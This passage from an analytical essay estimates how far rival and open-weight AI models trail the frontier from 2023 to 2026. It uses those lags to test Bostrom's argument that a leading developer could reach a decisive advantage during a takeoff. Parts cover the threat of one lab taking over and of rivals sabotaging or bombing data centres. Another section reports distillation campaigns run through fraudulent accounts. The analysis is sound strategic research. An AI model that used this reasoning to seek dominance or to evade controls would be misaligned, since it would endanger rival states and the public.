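In all these calculations, the follower carries on with its own project while the leader pulls away. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a government that expected to lose everything in a few months might prefer to attack. Christiano made a similar point in Grace's reading group in 2014. He thought that an economically dominant AI firm was much more likely to have its property confiscated by force than to start seizing other people's.

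Sabotage could succeed just by delaying the leader's project. In Bostrom's example the leader is six months ahead and needs a lead of more than three, so a three-month setback would be enough to let the follower reach its crossover in time. A longer lead allows for more delay, but it doesn't remove the danger. If a rival can notice what is happening and attack within four months, a leader with a 12-month takeoff is vulnerable whether it is six months ahead or sixty. To avoid this, it would have to finish within those four months, hide what it was doing, or defend its computers. A very long lead might make an attack more likely, because the rival would have no hope of catching up by other means.

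Sytsma's simulations suggest that a rival would have reason to act early. They tested restrictions on chips, investment and markets rather than bombs, but the logic is similar. In one set, the follower began restricting the leader's access to hardware and slowing its research once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases when the leader's technology was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12 per cent when it was. Starting earlier raised the latter figure to about 25 per cent. The 93 per cent figure comes from only about 80 simulations, but the difference is large.

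Sabotage might provoke the leader to retaliate, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and an attacker would have to accept that risk before it could be sure that the lead was decisive. The attacker would also need to know where to strike. In 1949 American planners could not name a single Soviet atomic plant worth bombing. Large data centres are much easier to find, though the leader could spread its work among many of them or keep copies of its models elsewhere.

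Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, neither of which could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union never bombed each other's nuclear plants. The Soviets used spies inside the Manhattan Project to copy the bomb, which made sense for a country that expected to build its own within a few years. A government that had given up on catching up would have less to gain from copying and more reason to attack.

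## How far rivals and open-weight models trail the leaders, 2023 to 2026

By most tests, the closest followers in AI have trailed the leaders by between a few weeks and ten months, apart from some gaps of about a year or more in 2023 and early 2024. Outsiders can now measure these gaps because many companies release models that can be put through the same tests. A government needs to know how far behind it is before it can decide that catching up is hopeless.

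### Turning scores into months

Many of the measurements use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI compiles the index by combining each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The frontier is the highest score any model has reached so far.

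A follower's lag is the time between the frontier first reaching its score and the follower's release. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 157.3 in the September 2026 edition of the index. The first model to score that high was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 133 days later, a lag of about 4.4 months. The gap can also be measured in points. The best model that day, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, about 5 points above Kimi K3.

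The gap in points and the gap in months can move differently. On 11 September 2024, the best open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, was one point below the frontier. The next day, OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and the gap grew to almost 8 points. If near-ties don't count as catching up, the gap in time was about two and three-quarter months on both days, because the frontier had first passed Llama's score in June.

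Between 16 June and 15 July 2026, neither the best closed model nor the best open-weight model changed, so the gap between them stayed at about 10.5 points. The lag in time still grew from 6.9 months to 7.9, because each day without a better open-weight model added a day to it. Kimi K3 then cut the lag to 4.4 months.

How many months a model trails also depends on how fast the frontier advances. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since reasoning models appeared. A 7-point gain would take 14 months at the old rate but takes only six at the new one. This effect led Kokotajlo to correct his own argument.

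### How far behind open-weight models are

Some early lags were long. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open-weight model, caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. But the gap briefly closed in July 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The gap opened again with the reasoning models. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's o1 was 20 percentage points ahead of the best open-weight model then available, Microsoft's Phi-4, on a test of graduate-level science, and 29 points ahead on hard competition mathematics. These large leads didn't last. Five weeks after o1 came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that scores only 3 points below o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

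In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of 3.5 months since the start of 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It rounded the average down to three months in its headline. The average gap in points was 7, with an interval of 0 to 14.

The next estimate, from May 2026, covers only the first five months of that year. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and measured how long ago the frontier had pulled clearly ahead of it. To judge this, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as level with an older leader if it beat that leader in at least 5 per cent of the resamples.

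This rule favors the trailing model, which can score lower in 95 of 100 resamples and still count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six. Six months also fits better with the 8-point gap, because the frontier gains 14 points a year and so takes almost seven months to gain 8.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind. Four months is well within the uncertainty interval of the earlier estimate, which is an average over almost three years. The methods also differ. The earlier calculation measured the lag only at scores that both kinds of model had reached, so it left out scores that open-weight models had yet to match.

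### Hacking

Governments have paid particular attention to how well models can break into computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in this skill.

The shorter figure comes from 70 fairly narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. The longer figure comes from tests in which a model has to attack simulated networks without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months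 older.

DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the report, was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leader in hacking even at release, so its lag there was at or beyond the top of AISI's range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may get stuck due to poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

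AISI had found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It warned that the narrowing might not continue. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded, and no open-weight model had yet matched them. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on a version of the ECI that covers only hacking. The April jumps may have widened the gap again, but it is hard to be sure because Epoch used different tests.

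The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar view of GLM-5.2. It judged that the model was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that outperformed it, came out less than three weeks before GLM-5.2, so that result is weak evidence about the length of the lag.

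### Why the figures disagree

Several groups have tested GLM-5.2, and comparing their results shows how much a single model's lag depends on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, uses its own Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an earlier version of that index to calculate the lag of every open-weight model that was the best open-weight model available at its release. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses four benchmarks of long computer tasks, such as programming and web research.

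| Test | Leading model in the comparison | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks, from AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Long computer tasks, from Cloutier and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 6 months or less |
| Simulated network attack, from AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| ECI, from the scores of Epoch AI | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |

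The longest lag is twice the shortest. Lags on the ECI are not always longer than on the Intelligence Index, so one can't simply correct for the difference. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, was 9.8 months behind on the Intelligence Index and only 3.4 on the ECI. The 9.8-month figure may be less reliable. The Intelligence Index uses benchmarks that are hard for 2026 models, so older models all score low and their order is partly noise.

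The choice of starting date can affect the measured gap as much as the choice of test. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it scored higher than o1-mini, released 4.3 months earlier, and lower than o1, released 1.1 months earlier. R1 was 4.3 months behind if the gap is counted from o1-mini's release, but 1.1 months behind if it is counted from when the frontier first passed R1's score, with the release of o1. Both figures are correct, and they differ because OpenAI jumped 6 points in one release. Nobody can say when it would have reached the scores in between.

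Open-weight models also do better on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, than on private ones. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long open-weight models took to reach each one after a closed model had. The lag was roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. It was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since on both kinds of benchmark.

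The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open-weight models train more on the public test questions or very similar ones. Epoch AI gives this as a reason its four-month estimate may be too low. Artificial Analysis has responded to the same problem by raising the share of its index that developers cannot see in advance.

Private benchmarks may somewhat overstate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. To keep their questions secret, testers often run a Chinese open-weight model through an outside hosting company instead of sending the questions to its developer. The host can make small setup mistakes that lower the model's scores unnoticed. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open-weight ones, so a closed model is more likely to reach a given score early by luck. OpenAI has also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks,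 which could have made closed models look better than they were. The true lag is probably longer than the public benchmarks suggest and shorter than the private ones do.

Lags are also longer on tests of more unusual skills. On a benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture, the best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and Epoch AI put open-weight models about seven months behind. This estimate is rough because the test has only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, but few developers had probably trained for it.

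Cloutier and colleagues disagree that the gap has grown. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of the era. In the reasoning era, they took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which came out in September 2024, with an updated R1 in May 2025. In the current era, when models carry out long computer tasks, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era and call the trend "remarkably consistent".

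The latest step was smaller than 4.25, which is half of 8.5. The trend also depends on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues used. On the ECI, the original R1 passed o1-preview after 4.3 months. Open-weight models then took four to five months to pass Opus 4.5 and seven to pass GPT-5.2, so the lag did not fall on that index. Cloutier and colleagues are cautious about what their scores mean. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their tests five weeks after Fable 5 came out, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

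None of these lags accounts for price. One full attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could make more attempts with the cheaper models, which might make up for part of the difference in ability.

### The nearest rival

The lag of open-weight models measures how long a new ability takes to reach everyone with enough computing power. AISI uses it to estimate how long defenders have to prepare before people can run a model with a given level of hacking ability on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model. Models small enough for a home computer's graphics card take up to a year to match the frontier, according to Epoch AI. A developer can also launch a model before releasing its weights.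 Moonshot announced that Kimi K3's weights would follow at the end of July, two weeks after the launch, and by then the lag was nearly five months.

Bostrom's argument is about the nearest follower, which in AI has usually been another company with a closed model. The ECI can also be used to measure this lag. For each model that set a new record, the table gives the time until another developer's model scored higher, based on Epoch AI's scores and release dates as of 1 September 2026. OpenAI makes the GPT models and those whose names begin with o, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini.

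| Record model | Released | First rival to pass it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 11.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | o1-mini | 2.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 |
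| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | o3 | 0.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 3.2 |
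| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 |

The median lag is 3.2 months. Claude Fable 5 is missing because no rival had passed it by 1 September, 84 days after its release. In one case, the first rival to catch up was an open-weight model, DeepSeek's R1, so OpenAI's nearest competitor and the general public gained the ability to match o1-mini on the same day.

Some of these lags depend on very small differences in score. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 1.8 months after GPT-5.2 Pro and scores 154.98, compared with 155.07 for GPT-5.2 Pro. In an earlier edition of the index, which Epoch AI used to compare how long models had led, Opus 4.6 was ahead by 0.8 points. The lag is therefore 1.8 months in the earlier edition and 4.1 in the current one, although individual scores are uncertain by several points. The 7.1-month lag for o3 also depends on a small difference. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's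 company xAI, came out 2.8 months after o3 and is now 0.15 points below it, but was slightly above it in the May 2026 edition.

The measured lags may also be too long because the index leaves out models with too few benchmark results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, but the index has no score for it. If it was better than o3, Google was three and a half months behind OpenAI at that level instead of seven. The 17 lags are not independent, since Gemini 3 Pro ended four of them at once.

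The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model changed 17 times after February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. These figures make the race look closer than it was, because a company can replace its own top model before a rival catches up. In the September edition, OpenAI overtook itself in eight of the 17 changes, counting from GPT-4's loss of the lead. OpenAI had the top model for almost six months from December 2025 to June 2026. It released four record models in that time, and rivals took between 1.5 and 4.1 months to pass each one.

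The other nine changes put a different company in first place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all held the lead, and in September 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's newest model just ahead of OpenAI's. The company leading when a takeoff began might therefore be ahead partly because of when it released its models.

Bostrom's table records gaps between countries, and in AI that gap is longer than the gap between companies. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over the same period, with a range of four to 14. Kimi K3, the highest-scoring Chinese model as of September 2026, was 4.4 months behind when it came out.

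### Against a lead of three months

In Bostrom's example of a 12-month takeoff with a crossover after nine months, the leader needs a lead of more than three months. Bostrom made up the takeoff and crossover times to illustrate his reasoning, and nobody has measured either. He also made up a six-month lead, but the measured lags can replace it.

Eight of the 17 lags for rival companies are shorter than three months and nine are longer. If Grok 4 counts as level with o3, and Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2 Pro, ten are shorter and seven are longer. A rival 1.5 months behind, as Anthropic was after GPT-5.5 Pro, would reach its crossover halfway through the leader's final three months. A rival 4.1 months behind would reach it about a month after the leader had finished.

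Most estimates put open-weight models too far behind to reach the crossover before the leader finishes, though sometimes not by much. With a lag of four months, an open-weight model would reach the crossover in month 13, one month too late. With the six-month lag from Epoch's stricter rule, it would be three months too late, and with the eight to ten months from private benchmarks, five to seven. The October 2025 estimate is the exception, because its interval starts at 1.1 months and so includes lags too short for the leader to finish first. In this example, the leader would usually finish before the general public had a system at the crossover, but would have only about an even chance of finishing before its closest competitor had one.

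This assumes that lags measured in ordinary times would stay the same during a takeoff. Kokotajlo expected leads, measured in months, to shrink as progress sped up. The arrival of reasoning models is a small test of that, since the frontier then began to rise more than twice as fast. The median lag was 2.4 months for the five records before o1-mini and 3.4 months for the 12 from o1-mini onwards. The lags did not shrink, so the leaders' advantage in points must have grown. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a lead, but five cases are very few, and one of them is GPT-4's lead of almost a year. A takeoff would also be a much greater change of speed. All these dates are also release dates, which can be months after a company first had the model.

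The invented durations matter more than uncertainty in the scores. If the last stretch of the takeoff took one month instead of three, 15 of the 17 lags between rivals would be long enough for the leader to finish first. If it took six months, only the lags for GPT-4 and o3 would be long enough, and the o3 lag depends on a score difference of 0.15 points.

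## How AI advances reach followers, and what secrecy changes

A company starting from scratch could hardly match a leading AI model in three months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes that the final training run alone takes about that long, and a follower must first work out what to train. Eight of the 17 lags between rival companies are shorter than three months, so in most of those cases the follower must already have been working towards the same thing, as the Americans were when Gagarin flew. Copying could explain more of the longer lags than of the shorter ones. AI companies have learned from one another in most of the ways that the Soviet Union learned about the bomb, and in one way that was not available to it.

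### Published research and released products

In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, based on that design, and with GPT-4 in 2023 it was well ahead of Google. OpenAI built its business on a competitor's published research, whereas the Soviets had learned little new from the Smyth Report.

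The leading companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, design or training data. DeepSeek has been more open about its methods, several of which save computing power. Epoch AI doubts that published ideas do much to close the gap, because the leaders can use them too.

Followers can sometimes come close to a leader's results without knowing the details of its method. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier program, but DeepMind at first gave only a broad outline of how it worked. With that outline and the knowledge that the problem could be solved, a small academic team built a rough equivalent, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months, and published it on the same day that DeepMind published its full method. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on the standard test, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold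 2.

After OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, several companies released their own within months. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks, but Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many.

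Hiroshima had likewise shown other governments that a bomb would not be a waste of money. But the Soviets still had no reactor and very little uranium, whereas DeepSeek already had the chips and a strong ordinary model that it could train to reason. In that respect, DeepSeek was more like France in 1967, which mainly needed to know which hydrogen bomb design to trust.

### Learning from a rival's model

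Nuclear tests also left debris, and Britain seems to have learned the hydrogen bomb's two-stage design from it. A released AI model can reveal more than debris because a follower can ask it questions. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competing systems.

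OpenAI first accused DeepSeek of breaking such rules in early 2025. In a memo of 12 February 2026, it told Congress that DeepSeek was still doing so and had found new ways to avoid detection (Taipei Times, 2026). Later that month, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

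Outsiders can't check these figures. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips. Even if the figures are right, they don't explain every Chinese success. Epoch AI treats 10,000 tokens, or fragments of text, as a plausible length for one exchange. By that measure, MiniMax collected at least 100 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.5 billion, less than half of what DeepSeek used when it distilled R1 into smaller models. Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, was not among the companies Anthropic accused.

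But Anthropic could count only the accounts it caught, and DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies. Mahmood (2026) told a House of Representatives committee that the committee's 2025 report had found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models to create R1.

Chinese documents show that distilling US models is common, but not how much of it is done in secret. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other records for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training an Alibaba model on about 5,000 answers from o1, which OpenAI had previewed two months earlier. They also warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

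DeepSeek's experiments give some idea of how much distillation helps. The company trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on material from R1. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, the largest of these student models 62.1 and the smallest 33.8. The largest came closer to R1 in mathematics, scoring 94.3 per cent to R1's 97.3. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It also thinks students may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

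A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, also crediting advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that American security agencies made the accusation publicly in September 2026, saying Chinese companies had significantly shortened their development times. China's commerce ministry denied wrongdoing and said Americans had extensively distilled Chinese models. Thorbecke (2026, in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*) quotes Elon Musk telling a court that distillation is something "generally all the AI companies do". The account from the two people familiar with Chinese developers seems the most likely, since it fits both Epoch AI's estimate and the companies' continued heavy spending on their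 own research.

Soviet scientists could study only the fallout that drifted over them, and they misread the debris of 1954. A distiller can choose its questions and ask again if an answer is unclear. But an AI company can close accounts or stop selling a model, a control the Americans did not have over drifting fallout. A follower that depends on distillation therefore depends partly on the leader's willingness to sell. Distillation can also do little to help a follower overtake the leader, because the follower has less to learn from a model weaker than its own.

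### Staff and theft

William Penney took his knowledge of the bomb from Los Alamos to Britain, and the Soviets took Nikolaus Riehl and his co-workers from Germany. AI companies offer their competitors' employees more money. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and three years later its Claude 3 Opus became the first model from outside OpenAI to beat GPT-4 on the ECI.

In a more recent example, Meta hired many researchers from several rivals in 2025. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which was about two months behind the frontier in the May edition of Epoch AI's index. Meta was also spending heavily on data centres, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new staff. Hiring can also hint at a company's plans, even if the new employee brings no secrets. Cloutier and colleagues mention OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, known for his poker-playing programs, as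 one of the signs that the company was working on reasoning.

Staff also move towards the leaders. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes probably do more to close the gaps between American companies than the gap between the United States and China. This may be a small part of why American rivals usually trail one another by about three months, while Chinese models trail by seven.

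Theft of a finished model is the one channel with no real counterpart in the Cold War. Bostrom pointed out that a thief could carry a model off on a memory device. Something similar happened in 2023, when someone posted the weights, or trained parameters, of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta gave it to approved researchers. Llama was not a leading model, and Meta released its successor to the public anyway. Thieves can also take methods instead of models from leading companies. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about its AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. This channel is the hardest to assess because a government that had stolen a leading closed model would have good reason not to say so.

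Stealing a model's weights would save a thief far more time than the stolen bomb plans saved the Soviets, who still had years of work to do. The thief could run the model as soon as it had enough chips.

Improving the model would take longer. Suppose a follower steals the leader's model at the crossover point in Bostrom's example, when the leader needs three more months to finish its takeoff. If the follower has a tenth as many chips, and progress is proportional to the number of chips, it will need 30 months. The delay would be shorter if extra chips brought diminishing returns, or if the follower could steal the next version too. Even so, theft alone might not let the follower keep up.

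### Chips in place of uranium

Scarce uranium delayed the Soviet bomb, and computing chips are the closest equivalent in AI. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Companies use most of their computing power for experiments rather than for training the final model. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more for experiments than for final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply copy the leaders' discoveries.

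The United States bans the sale of its most advanced chips to China but has been less consistent about the next best. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. One condition was that a product's total shipments to China could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers (Federal Register, 2026).

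Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to import. A developer in Beijing can use a data centre in Malaysia, whereas a government in the 1940s could not have rented time on a foreign reactor and used it from its own capital. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies before the US government acted on 16 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the new rule requires overseas data centres to identify end users when they serve companies in China and some other countries.

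The rule also requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, or a linked group of data centres, that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a large training run might achieve a third of that. At this rate, 750 chips would take about nine months to do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026. Lower-precision arithmetic could shorten the run, but Moonshot would also need chips for experiments. A company that kept within the limit could still do useful research, but would struggle to train a leading model.

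Followers also benefit because the computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb of a given design is fixed. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scores more than four points higher on the ECI than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February of that year, yet Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about an eighth as much computing to train it. A chip shortage therefore hinders a follower less in matching the leader's earlier models than in catching up with the leader, which can use the same efficiency gains to train better models.

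The Soviet Union mined its poor ore regardless of the cost, and China may do something similar with its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) reports that DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei chips. It also reports that Zhipu has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because China can't expand chip production quickly, but is much less sure about the longer term. Writing for OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026, in *AI and International Security*) still treat it as an open question whether computing will be a decisive resource for national power.

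### Leads that outsiders cannot see

Most measured lags run from one company's release date to another's, but a company may have had a model for months before releasing it. Suppose the leader finished its model *a* months before release, and the follower finished a model of the same ability *b* months before its own release. Then

true lag = measured lag + a − b.

The measured lag is correct if both waited equally long, too short if the leader waited longer, and too long if the follower did.

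Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months (218 days) before releasing it. Anthropic passed GPT-4 on the ECI with Claude 3 Opus, which it released 11.6 months after GPT-4 came out. If Anthropic finished training Claude 3 Opus two months before releasing it, the true lag was almost 17 months.

Release dates can also put companies in the wrong order. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. In the meantime, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and held first place on the ECI for less than a month. If o3 was already as good in December as it was in April, Google was never ahead, but OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it.

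Anthropic may have had a similar hidden lead in the spring of 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and later that month OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took first place on the ECI. No Anthropic model on the index passed it until Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. If Mythos Preview was already about as good as Fable 5, Anthropic's measured lag of 1.5 months was really a lead. Cloutier and colleagues suggest that Mythos may have finished training in mid-February, which would be 114 days before Fable 5's release. That is about half of GPT-4's delay, so hidden leads are not new and have not obviously grown.

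A company can also release a model but withhold some of what it can do. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and reserved the full hacking functions for a small group of testers. Comparing a follower's model with the public version may therefore understate the follower's lag in hacking, even if the comparison is fair in other subjects.

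Withholding a model can make the real gap longer as well as harder to see. Followers can't distil a model they can't query, and if the model's existence is secret, they may not even know that the advance is possible. Rival developers knew that Mythos Preview existed, much as everyone knew about the bomb after Hiroshima, but they couldn't study its answers as they could study o1's.

A company that keeps its AI secret and sells nothing also has less money for chips, which was Christiano's objection to the idea that a company could win by hoarding. Anthropic and OpenAI have avoided most of this lost revenue by selling slightly weaker or more restricted models while using the best ones themselves. Governments may restrict access too. Thorbecke reports that in 2026 the American government briefly barred foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own staff, from using Anthropic's top models,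 and that China was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models.

### Whether the gaps will grow

Epoch AI expects AI to become much more useful for AI research in the next few years and thinks this could widen the gap even if the leaders' advantage in computing stays the same. A company with ten times as many chips can't hire ten times as many good researchers, but it may be able to run ten times as many AI ones. It can also use its best model for this work before any rival has access to it. This would make a lead in quality self-reinforcing, the condition that most often led to extreme dominance in Sytsma's model of economic competition.

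Large gains from using AI in AI research are still mostly a forecast. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gains so far were perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing". Followers can use AI for research too, and if their best model is four months behind the leader's, it should help them about as much as the leader's model helped four months earlier. They would be worse off mainly because they would have fewer chips and so could run fewer copies. Chips may therefore matter even more once AI does most of the research.

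Copying could still keep the gaps short. Cloutier and colleagues find that the gap between closed and open-weight models has so far moved in cycles. A leading company makes an advance and sells it widely, then others work out what it did and catch up. The arrival of reasoning models fits this pattern well. The pattern might not continue if the leader stopped selling its best models, because followers would have less to examine.

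Measurements from 2026 don't clearly show whether the gap between the best American and Chinese models was narrowing or widening. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an analysis of scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. The best Chinese model was 15 per cent behind the best American one early in the year, 9 per cent behind in May and 3 per cent behind by the start of October, when the scores were 81.1 and 83.4. But in late November, Tom's Hardware reported Intelligence Index scores of 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 28 per cent by the same calculation. American companies had released better models in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had changed the index in ways that hurt Chinese models. Still, the gap is unlikely to have grown ninefold in eight weeks, so most of the discrepancy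 probably comes from differences between the two tests.

Lags in months are easier to compare, and they didn't clearly grow during 2026 either. Open-weight models had fallen further behind on the ECI by July, but Kimi K3 then brought the lag back to about its spring level. The lag in hacking may have grown by October. Rivals passed the record models that OpenAI released from February to April about as quickly as they had passed earlier ones. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, compared with three to six in September, if chips and distillation become harder to get.

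The November chip rule came too late to explain any of these figures. Data centres that already served Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence, so some could continue until about mid-February 2027. If a training run then takes three months, the first Chinese models trained entirely under the rule may not appear until May.
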